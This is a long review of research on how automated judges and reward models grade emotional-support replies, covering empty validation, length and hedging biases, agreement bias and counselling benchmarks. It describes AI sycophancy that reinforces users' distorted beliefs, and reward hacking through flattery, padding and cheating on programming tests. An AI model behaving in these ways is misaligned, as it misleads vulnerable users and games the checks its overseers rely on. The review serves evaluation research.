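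If the person in the care-home car park has needs of 12 on the cognitive axis, 4 on the affective axis and 6 on the proactive axis, their needs arrow has a length of √(144 + 16 + 36) = 14. If the plain reply about the sister's remark earns one cognitive and one proactive point, it scores (1 × 12 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 6)/14, or 1.29. The table compares this score with those of two other possible replies.

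| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Strength | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and specific | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| Moving, puts an unspoken grief into words | 0 | +3 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Platitudes | −2 | −2 | −2 | 3.46 | −0.91 | −3.14 |

The moving reply is more than twice as strong as the plain one but scores lower, because it mostly meets a need that this person barely has. The platitudes are the strongest. Strength counts positive and negative points alike, so heavy penalties from the judge can also make a reply "strong".

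### Ninety-eight swapped replies

EMPA's main test of empty warmth keeps the conversation the same but replaces a reply with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans unrelated to the context, or psychological jargon that over-interprets the person. The researchers made 98 pairs of original and replacement replies. A measure that tracks substance should fall after the swap.

The table shows three measures. The rubric-only version keeps the judge's ratings but replaces the formula with a weighted sum. The last row has the same name as in the EMPA paper's results table.

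| Measure | Average change | Fell | Unchanged | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA's score | −4.36 | 81.6% | 3.1% | 15.3% |
| Rubric-only | −0.36 | 85.9% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| "LLM Judge (No-Rubric, Direct)" | +1.65 | 25.5% | 4.1% | 70.4% |

The paper describes the figures in the last row in two ways. The table presents them as the results of a judge with no rubric, while the text presents them as the results of the "magnitude term", which is the strength of the reply without its direction. If they came from the judge, it preferred the empty reply in seven pairs out of ten, which would be strong evidence that judges reward vocabulary over substance. But the magnitude term is one half of EMPA's own formula, not a model's opinion of the reply.

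The second reading seems more likely. The appendices include the rubrics, scoring keys, formulas and a full persona card, but no prompt, rating scale or model name for a judge working without a rubric. The text also describes the test as an attempt to replace EMPA's score with one of its components. However, a figure caption mentions a direct judge, so the matter isn't settled.

The numbers also fit the second reading. In the worked example, replacing the plain reply with the platitudes raises strength by 2.05 and lowers EMPA's score by 4.43. In the published averages, strength rises by 1.65 and EMPA's score falls by 4.36.

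If the row does show strength, the rise may reflect how firmly the judge disapproved of the empty replies, because heavy penalties also increase strength. The paper instead attributes the rise to a bias towards "surface intensity". The prompt for the direct judge is not documented, so the 25.5% figure is not good evidence that such judges prefer warm, empty replies.

The rubric-only result is clearer and favors automated judges. The rubric-only score fell slightly more often than EMPA's own score. The judge's ratings were evidently enough to catch most of the empty replies without the geometry. The two scores use different scales, so the sizes of their changes can't be compared directly, although the paper treats the rubric-only score's small average fall as a sign of low sensitivity.

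However, the judge's rubric already described the fault being tested. It requires penalties on all three axes for "performative empathy", which includes formulaic comfort and ornate rhetoric, and it instructs the judge to expect negative scores as the norm. The developers refined these instructions against real model replies. The test therefore shows that a judge can detect empty warmth when its rubric describes it, but not whether the judge would avoid penalizing a reply that was both warm and perceptive. A judge that marked down every kind phrase would also have done well, because the researchers built all 98 replacements to be bad.

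The swaps also changed more than warmth or substance alone. The paper treats the entire reply as the one factor that differs within each pair, so wording, content and possibly length all changed together. It also doesn't give separate results for the three kinds of replacement, so the results for platitudes, which are the closest to warm but empty replies, can't be separated from those for slogans and jargon.

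### The same reply for a different person

EMPA's second test keeps the reply the same but changes the person it is meant for. For 251 replies, the researchers edited the persona card to move some needs from high to low priority, and added matching preferences, such as a dislike of analytic conclusions and abstract jargon. "That sounds incredibly hard" is equally warm whoever reads it, so a judge that scored only the wording would give the same score both times.

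All 251 replies initially had positive scores, averaging 2.61. After the change, EMPA's score fell in 72.5% of pairs, by an average of 1.22. The median change was only −0.17, so a minority of large falls accounted for most of the average.

Some of this effect comes from the scoring formula. The person in the car park needed 12 on the cognitive axis and 4 on the affective axis. Swapping those two numbers would lower the plain reply's score from 1.29 to 0.71 even if the judge's ratings of the reply stayed the same. The rubric-only score, which leaves out this geometry, fell in 46.2% of pairs and did not change in 44.2%. In many cases, then, the judge seems to have rated the reply much the same for both people, and the difference in score came from the formula.

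The choice of replies probably added to the fall. The researchers used only replies with positive scores, which would have included some that scored high by chance and would tend to score lower on any second rating. Rating the replies again with the original card would show how much of the fall this explains.

The test also gives the judge a card listing what the person wants to hear. In an ordinary conversation, the judge would have to work this out from the person's messages. In EMPA, the judge also turns the card into the numbers that describe the person's needs. A mistake there would point the needs arrow in the wrong direction and distort every score that follows.

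### Reassurance without progress

EMPA also ranks language models on 30 simulated conversations. Seed 2.0 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 104 on outcomes, but Gemini came second overall and Seed came sixth. Seed ranked lower partly because it scored 60 for efficiency, which mostly measures how much useful support each turn adds. The top-ranked model, Claude 4.6 Opus, scored 121.

The paper attributes this gap to "validation loops", in which an assistant keeps acknowledging the person's feelings without helping them understand the problem or decide what to do. Judges that score one reply at a time can easily miss this, because each reply may be reasonable on its own. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) similarly reports that judges favoured models that avoided confronting resistant clients.

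The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers inferred the loops from how the scores changed during the conversation, and a low efficiency score shows only that the judge saw slow progress. The researchers also gave half of the simulated people a high threshold for empathy and programmed them to reject generic comfort, so an assistant that relied on such comfort was bound to do badly with them, whatever its effect on real people.

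EMPA provides little human evidence on whether a higher score means that someone in distress would feel better supported. In a small pilot, annotators studied a persona card and rated replies as if they were that person. They disagreed substantially, especially about people whose lives were far from their own, such as elite climbers or people with rare diseases. EMPA gives no agreement statistic and concludes, reasonably, that the ratings could not serve as a standard.

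### Kind replies that confirm a harmful belief

Other tests pair two replies that are about equally warm but do different things. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* to study a hidden form of sycophancy. Sycophancy generally means agreeing with or flattering the user when an accurate reply would not. In the hidden form, the reply sounds supportive but reinforces a distorted belief.

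In one example, a person who is repeatedly exhausted says that they must be "just a useless person". Cognitive behavioural therapists call this distortion labelling, because the person treats a bad experience as proof of what they are. The assistant accepts the label instead of helping them question it. It gently suggests that they do have limits, and advises them to avoid anything that would keep proving it.

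Such a test can be easy to score well on without understanding the replies, as Han and colleagues' first benchmark shows. It contained 3,000 short dialogues, and their best method reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) of 0.94 in sorting replies into harmful, neutral and productive. But a simple classifier that used only words and word pairs scored above 0.92, and one that used only background information, such as which dataset the dialogue came from, scored 0.99.

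They then built a matched set of 500 messages, each with three replies, to remove these shortcuts. The harmful reply subtly reinforces the person's distorted belief. The productive one stays empathetic while encouraging the person to test the belief or take some control. The neutral one acknowledges the distress but does neither. All three types average 62 tokens (words or parts of words) and three sentences. No message appears in both the training and test data.

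The test used 306 replies, a third of them harmful. The only question was whether each reply was harmful. The first two rows of the table are calculated for comparison.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.49 |
| Always answering "not harmful" | 0.40 |
| Surface style, such as length and punctuation | 0.48 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.50 |
| Automated judge with a rubric | 0.35 |
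| Text similarity | 0.60 |
| Han and colleagues' structured method | 0.65 |

The two simple classifiers did about as well as a coin toss, which suggests that the matching worked. In the structured method, the language model DeepSeek-v4-pro estimates the person's emotional state and the strength of ten distorted thinking patterns before and after the reply. A small statistical model, rather than the language model, then uses these estimates to predict whether the reply was harmful.

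Han and colleagues argue that direct judges can mistake surface empathy for safety, but this can't fully explain the rubric judge's poor score. A judge that only erred by missing harmful replies would score at least 0.40, even if it missed all of them. To score 0.35, the rubric judge must also have labelled at least 43 of the 204 other replies as harmful. Kind wording may have led it to miss some harmful replies, but without a breakdown of its errors, one can't tell whether misses or false alarms were more common.

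The comparison also favoured the structured method because it had learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark. The text-similarity method had also learned from such examples, and it reached 0.60 without modelling the person's emotional state. Training may therefore explain much of the structured method's advantage over the rubric judge. The gap of 0.05 between the two trained methods is small for a test based on 102 messages.

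In a separate stress test, the ranking reversed. A direct DeepSeek judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.74 in a three-way classification, while two of the structured scorers reached 0.17 and 0.27. A version calibrated for the test reached 0.46. Han and colleagues explain that the test presented the direction of the reply in a format their scorers were not designed to read. The test had only 36 items, of which the direct judge classified 27 correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 86%. Still, the result counts against any general claim that direct judges can't recognise harm behind supportive language.

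Han and colleagues do not report having clinicians check the labels. A reply counts as harmful because they constructed it to be harmful. This is a serious gap, since the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study often disagreed about what made a reply good or safe. Some of the judge's false alarms may have been reasonable objections to replies labelled neutral. If a reply only acknowledges someone's despair, one clinician might consider it harmless while another might see a missed chance to challenge a dangerous belief.

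## Length, hedging and agreement in reward models and judges

A grader may also reward a supportive reply for being long, sounding certain or taking the user's side. Researchers have mostly tested these preferences on general tasks, such as trivia, school mathematics and questions of opinion. The results may not hold for emotional support, because a short or tentative reply might help a distressed person even if it would annoy someone looking up a fact.

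### Adding one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They tested length, structure and jargon on 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. They tested sycophancy on 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and vagueness on 100 questions about research on language technology. None of the questions concerned emotional support.

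GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The comparison is between the two rewrites, as in Reber and colleagues' method. For length, GPT-4o had to make the answer longer and change nothing else. The sycophantic version validated the user's perspective and mirrored their language. The vague version touched on many aspects of the topic without detail, while the specific version covered one aspect in depth at roughly the same length.

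Four reward models scored both versions, and three automated judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them. Three people also chose, and the majority counted as the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the share of pairs in which a grader prefers the version with the added feature its "skew". Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the grader and the human majority choose differently:

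$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|m_i - h_i\right|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the grader chooses the version with the added feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human majority's choice. Suppose people choose the longer reply in the first five of ten pairs, and a model chooses it in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but the model's miscalibration is 100%. A grader that chose at random would have an average miscalibration of 50%.

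The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. They preferred the version with jargon in 48% of pairs, compared with 21% for people. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose the structured version in 90% of pairs, about as often as people did. Average miscalibration across the five features was 39.4%. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is no better than choosing at random.

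The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but the automated judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

The human majority labels are a less reliable standard than they appear, because the three raters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on length, using a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Since the measure can't fall below 67%, the raters must have been unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs, and the same calculation gives 22% for sycophancy. Some of the graders' apparent errors on these features are therefore probably due to noise in the human labels. The raters agreed most on vagueness, but they were three of the paper's authors and knew what the study was testing.

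### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither reply had the feature, added it to the rejected reply, and kept the original preference. This gave the reward model more examples in which the longer or vaguer reply lost. They needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

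| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The retraining clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. It also made the models choose the longer reply less often, but did not clearly bring their choices closer to people's. Miscalibration on sycophancy may have risen slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the reward models already favored sycophantic replies less than people did, so the training moved them further from the human choices. The measure is limited here because it counts the majority human choice as correct even when people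 enjoy being flattered.

### Length, padding and information

The longer versions in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added some information as well as length. In the paper's example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains a recommended duration and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. Choosing such a version may partly reflect a preference for detail, although people usually chose the shorter one.

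Other general tests also find that judges favour longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken conversation, the judges' preference for longer responses was 17.3%, against 12.9% for people, so people shared most of this preference. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote them and the order in which they appeared. Doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the rubric score. For six-turn conversations, the ranking gain was 3.00 places. These are correlations, and a longer medical answer may contain more of the content that earns rubric points.

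*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) varied length while holding correctness fixed, using school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be expanded without changing the answer. Each problem had a wrong solution averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171 words, and an expanded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. A reward model that ignored padding would choose the correct solution over the wrong one just as often when the correct one was expanded.

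All five reward models tested failed this standard, but in different directions. DeBERTa, an older model, did no better than chance when the correct and wrong solutions were similar in length, but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models penalised the padding, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and apparently overcorrected.

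One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, penalised padding in a controlled test but still tended to give longer replies higher scores on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models (a rank correlation of 0.27). The longer replies may often have been better, or the prompts that called for longer replies may have received higher scores for other reasons.

The main defence of graders that favour length is that longer replies often say more, and a judge should reward the extra information. For the same reason, Fein and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues that separates the desirability of a reply from the density of its information. Adding "If he's too tired to talk, ask the staff how he has settled in" to the plain reply about the father in the care home makes it more useful, but adding an equally long sentence about how hard these times can be only makes it longer.

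*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges comparing answers to questions about images favoured more informative answers, which were usually longer, even when those answers were wrong. The judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Much of the judges' apparent skill had come from a test in which the more informative answer was usually right.

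*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) includes a judge prompt that penalizes length, on the grounds that very long replies may cause stress to distressed users. If the reply that would have won is 300 to 480 words long, its advantage drops by one level. A reply of more than 480 words must be significantly better to win. These thresholds are a design choice, and they would not catch padding in shorter replies.

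Among human readers, length may have helped a chatbot outscore physicians in 2023, but Gueorguieva and colleagues found that AI replies can score higher without being longer. A direct test would be to make two longer versions of each supportive reply, one with padding and one with relevant detail, and have automated judges and clinicians score all the versions.

### Uncertainty, vagueness and referral

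Hedging marks a statement as uncertain, as in "it may be that". A vague statement lacks detail but can still sound confident. Advice to see a professional is a recommendation, and it can be hedged, vague, both or neither. A grader may treat these three features very differently.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested uncertainty markers with a benchmark called EMBER. Its first part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in neutral, confident and uncertain versions. GPT-4o inserted the markers, and people checked that the results read naturally. The judge saw the reference answer and decided whether the reply was correct, so the added words should have made no difference.

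Uncertain wording made a large difference for some judges. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in the neutral version, but only 73.7% in the uncertain one. Llama 3 8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while Llama 3 70B fell by only three percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more correct answers when they were worded uncertainly. People were almost unaffected, with an accuracy of 87.3% on a sample of neutral answers and 87.0% on the uncertain versions.

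In the second part of EMBER, judges choose between a correct and an incorrect reply. All five judges chose the correct reply less often when it alone contained an uncertainty marker. The share of correct choices fell from 93.3% to 88.3% for GPT-4o and from 92.9% to 86.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added uncertainty markers to that model's replies. Some markers may have changed more than the expressed confidence, since "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" reads almost like a refusal. These judges are also several generations old.

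Newer reward models show the same tendency on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fein and colleagues placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. Ideally, a reward model that can identify the correct answer would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five reward models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge.

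Automated judges and reward models tend to penalise replies that admit uncertainty but favour vague ones. GPT-4o was among the judges in both EMBER and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove wrong, so raters may have penalised them less in the training data. An explicit "I'm not sure", by contrast, draws the grader's attention to a possible error.

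Both tendencies would be unfortunate in emotional support. The plain reply about the care home begins "It sounds as if your sister's remark is what keeps you in the car." The hedge is accurate, because the writer is guessing about another person's mind. "Family changes stir up many feelings" has no hedge, but it contains almost nothing specific to this person.

No study described so far has added or removed hedges in supportive replies and had a judge rescore them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* names dialogue replies as a gap in the research. The closest evidence from mental health is only a correlation, and it runs in the opposite direction. The AI answers in Wang and colleagues' study contained more hedging words and received higher human ratings.

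It is also uncertain whether the preference for vagueness extends to emotional support. The vague answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were broad surveys of research topics, which differ from empty comfort. In EMPA's swap test, the judge marked down most of the empty replies, but its rubric required it to penalise formulaic comfort.

CounselBench offers at most weak evidence that judges penalize referrals. The judges may have marked GPT-4 down for sending people to a professional, but those answers also withheld help. Comparing the same useful answer with and without a sentence recommending a therapist would show whether the referral itself lowers the score.

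### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Fein and colleagues tested agreement by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. For each reward model, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was a clear error. The ideal rate of agreement was 0% for wrong suggestions and 100% for correct ones.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a correct user |
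|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

DeBERTa was about as likely to agree with the user when the user was wrong as when the user was right. The newer models did better, but even the best of them stopped ranking its original top answer first in about a quarter of cases. Fein and colleagues found that a simple correction could not reduce the harmful agreement without side effects, such as losing some of the useful agreement.

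Other tests of current reward models find less reason for concern. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, reports that two models strongly penalised sycophancy, but this rests on only two pairs of replies. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) provides firmer evidence, though about politeness rather than agreement. Given pairs of sound medical replies that differed in politeness, a reward model scored the politer reply higher in 40% of the pairs, by an average margin of about one point.

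Skywork-Llama-8B also scored sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 of Puri and Prakash's test pairs, including 100 about relationships, by an average of 37 points. The replies in each pair were matched for length and hedging, so neither feature could easily explain the difference. A pleasant manner alone is therefore unlikely to make the model prefer plainly harmful advice, but a reply that gently takes one side of a quarrel is harder to judge.

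### How much agreement is in the preference data

A common explanation for sycophancy is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, and reward models learn this preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether raters prefer agreement, using three large collections of human preferences. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so confirming a correct claim does not count.

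The three collections used different kinds of raters. Chatbot Arena records votes by visitors. HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, used paid workers who imagined having written the requests. Community Alignment used raters from five countries. An automated judge placed each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human labels on 92% of 299 examples in one check and 93% of 99 in another.

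The last column of the table leaves out ties and is calculated from the published shares.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable reply won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the replies differed, raters leaned towards the more agreeable one, noticeably in two datasets and barely in the third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned nothing but this preference from the pairs behind the 59% would need to score the more agreeable reply only about 0.36 points higher.

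Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, because the gap is often largest where agreement is appropriate. Their breakdown by type of claim is less reassuring for emotional support. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
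|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Moral and interpersonal claims are the closest of these to an account of a family quarrel. On such claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. Across the datasets, the preference for validation was stronger when users seemed unreceptive to disagreement. The result depends heavily on who the raters are and how researchers ask them to choose, so it does not support a general conclusion about whether human preference data rewards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on these labels, so the figures show only what a model could learn from them.

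An automated judge can acquire the same preference from its rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewards replies that "validate their views" and penalises those that "challenge the user's position", so it favours endorsing users' views, not just validating their feelings. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so the examples don't show how common such rubrics are.

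Chi and colleagues showed that judges can notice endorsement in emotional support replies when asked about it. Testing whether endorsement also raises a judge's overall score would require scoring the same comforting reply with and without a sentence that takes the user's side.

### Length and sycophancy inside a reward model

A reward model converts each reply into a long list of numbers before reducing it to one score, so replies with similar lists tend to get similar scores. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the lists produced from replies that had earned high rewards by exploiting a weakness. The exploits were sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on programming tests, and none concerned emotional support.

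In the first version of their paper, Beigi and colleagues plot the replies in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. Sycophantic and overlong replies occupied nearly the same region, while the programming exploits formed a separate cluster nearby. The researchers suggest that sycophantic and overlong replies both exploit surface signs of helpfulness or engagement.

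A t-SNE plot can distort distances, but a second test is further evidence of the overlap. Beigi and colleagues trained detectors to tell exploits from genuine replies using the reward model's internal numbers. They scored the detectors by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on sycophancy scored 0.82 on sycophancy, 0.77 on length and only 0.58 on programming exploits. One trained on length scored 0.79 on length and 0.75 on sycophancy.

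Sycophantic replies may also be long, which could explain the overlap. When Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit the reward for sycophancy, its rate of length exploits rose from 8% to 35%. Training on length exploits raised sycophancy much less, from 36% to 42%. Training on programming exploits raised it to 59%, even though the plot places those exploits further from sycophancy. Closeness inside the reward model therefore doesn't reliably predict which exploit will lead to another.

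The overlap still matters for anyone who wants to correct one bias at a time. A detector for overlong replies may also catch some sycophantic ones, but penalizing length can replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made a model's answers shorter but overconfident.

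## Scoring whole counselling conversations

A judge that scores one reply at a time can miss a validation loop, such as a counsellor sending message after message like the warm care-home reply. A single reply also doesn't show what the counsellor does when a client changes the subject or rejects a suggestion. A judge that reads the whole conversation can take both into account. Researchers usually simulate the client, as in EMPA, so the score also depends on how the simulated client behaves.

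### Clients who resist

*When Clients Stop Following*, published in June 2026, starts from the problem that many simulated clients go along with whatever the counsellor suggests after a few turns, even if they object at first. This looks like therapeutic progress, and a judge may credit the counsellor for it.

The researchers built simulated clients that are harder to win over. Each has a written set of beliefs, including beliefs about counselling, in a format taken from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Before replying, the model playing the client identifies the topic, checks whether it touches one of these beliefs, and decides whether the counsellor's message confirmed what the client feared. If it did, the client is likely to argue or withdraw. For instance, someone who expects people to blame them for their father's move would bristle at "Could you have waited a little longer?"

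Nineteen counsellor models talked to the same 30 resistant clients and, separately, to cooperative ones. Four were general-purpose models, eleven were specialised for counselling, and four were versions of STREAMS, the researchers' own system. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients, judged the conversations, and was also one of the counsellors.

The table shows the judge's scores for CBT skills and the share of turns in which the resistant clients openly resisted. The scores with cooperative clients come from adding the published differences to the scores with resistant clients.

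| Counsellor | Score, resistant clients | Score, cooperative clients | Turns with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.33 | 8.52 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.60 | 7.62 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.33 | 7.13 | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.86 | 7.44 | 52% |
| STREAMS-RG | 8.94 | 9.75 | 19% |
| STREAMS-RL | 7.87 | 9.28 | 23% |
| Specialised models (range) | 0.98 to 5.83 | 1.58 to 7.11 | 23% to 67% |

The general-purpose models scored far above the specialised ones, and all four scored higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. They often reassured cooperative clients and reflected their feelings, but with resistant clients they turned to safer, non-confrontational strategies, mainly explaining psychology and asking about the client's experience. The researchers conclude that the judge rewarded the models for avoiding the resistance.

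### Avoidance or skill?

A calm conversation could mean that the counsellor dodged the problem or handled it well. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at how often clients resisted and how many concrete people, places and things came up. They also measured how closely the counsellor's replies depended on what the client had just done:

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t \,\text{pmi}(p_t; c_{t+1})}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = -\log_2 P(p_t)$$

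Here $p_t$ is the client's turn and $c_{t+1}$ is the counsellor's response. Pointwise mutual information (pmi) is high when the two occur together more often than by chance. The weight $w_t$ makes unexpected client behaviour count for more. A behaviour that occurs half the time has a weight of 1, and one that occurs an eighth of the time has a weight of 3. A counsellor who did the same thing whatever the client did would score about zero.

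On this reasoning, a skilled counsellor should respond to surprises, let some resistance surface and still learn concrete details. But GPT-5.4 had the highest responsiveness of all 19 models with resistant clients, at 1.15, compared with 0.79 for STREAMS-RL. The researchers say GPT-5.4 used its responsiveness to defuse resistance, and cite its "low" resistance rate of 26%. Yet they call STREAMS-RL's lower rate of 23% moderate and treat its responsiveness as genuine.

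The strategy labels have a similar problem. Asking about the client's experience counts as avoidance in the general-purpose models but as part of a balanced approach in STREAMS. In their list of strategies, the researchers recommend explaining psychology to clients who resist therapy. Their instructions also allow the simulated client to stop resisting when an explanation contradicts its fear, so some of the smoothness may come from the simulator.

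Four licensed CBT practitioners rated conversations from two specialised models and the four versions of STREAMS, but none from a general-purpose model, so their ratings do not settle the matter. They scored STREAMS-RG highest for strategy, focus and progress. The judge had also scored STREAMS-RG well above both specialised models, although the researchers say that the practitioners' ratings contradict the judge's ranking. STREAMS-RG itself uses GPT-5.4 to write its replies, while a separate small model chooses the strategy.

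There is therefore better evidence that the strategy changed than that the change was a failure. Because the researchers were also promoting a rival system, their interpretation needs to be tested by having clinicians rate the general-purpose models without knowing which model they are rating.

### A rubric that penalises empty validation

In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), the judge's instructions distinguish comfort from progress. The team at the health company Sword Health worked with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model being tested plays the clinician, and a judge scores the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

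A clinician that validates "without any therapeutic direction" can score 1 or 2 for clinical competence. Over-validation also lowers the score for understanding and responding to the patient, and a stock phrase such as "Thanks for sharing" with no follow-through lowers the communication score. A judge following this rubric should mark down a counsellor that keeps sending the warm care-home reply.

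Twelve models each held 50 conversations of 20 turns, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored. The models' average scores ranged from 2.16 to 3.83. Pombal and colleagues take this as a sign that even leading models struggled, but the judge's prompt stated that most AI therapy conversations score between 2 and 4. The prompt also included five conversations with psychologists' scores, which would have helped anchor the scale. Still, the ranking of the models is more informative than the absolute scores.

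Even the ranking depended on the judge. GPT-5 came fourth when Claude judged, first when GPT-5 itself judged, and eighth when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged. The rankings agreed well overall despite this large disagreement about GPT-5, with each alternative judge ordering at least 86% of pairs of models as Claude did.

### Better on style than on understanding

To check the judge, four psychologists scored conversations between 20 simulated patients and three clinician models. The table shows how often the judge ranked two models in the same order as the psychologists' average score did, when both models had talked to the same patient. Guessing would give about 50%. The last column shows how often each psychologist agreed in this way with the average of the other three.

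| Criterion | Judge | Individual psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 73% | 57% to 74% |
| Ethical conduct | 71% | 56% to 74% |
| Therapeutic relationship | 61% | 45% to 59% |
| Clinical competence | 58% | 54% to 73% |
| Understanding and responding to the patient | 52% | 55% to 70% |
| Average of all five | 67% | 59% to 68% |

On the overall average, the judge did about as well as a psychologist. It did best on communication, which covers natural wording, repetition and shallow validation, but barely beat guessing on whether the clinician had understood the patient. As judges, GPT-5 and Gemini did little better on understanding, at 58% and 53%.

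These percentages rest on at most 60 pairs, and ties in the judge's scores may have lowered them. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings of all the conversations at once, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The judge's tau was lowest for the therapeutic relationship, at about 0.17, and was 0.23 for understanding. The psychologists often agreed poorly on both criteria too. The overall figure nonetheless overstates how well the judge assesses the substance of empathy.

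### Longer conversations and sicker patients

Scores fell on every criterion when the simulated patients had severe depression or anxiety, though by no more than 5%. Doubling the conversations from 20 to 40 turns lowered them considerably. Pombal and colleagues suggest that models are less able to stay consistent as the conversation grows. The judge may also have penalised repetition that matters less over ten replies than over twenty. In either case, a good score for a short conversation may not hold for a long one.

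Longer replies did not generally score higher here, though some graders favour them on general tasks. When the clinician models had to keep each turn below four sentences, their average score rose, although the best model's score fell. By default they wrote more than ten sentences per turn, and one psychologist complained of having to reread the text to piece it together.

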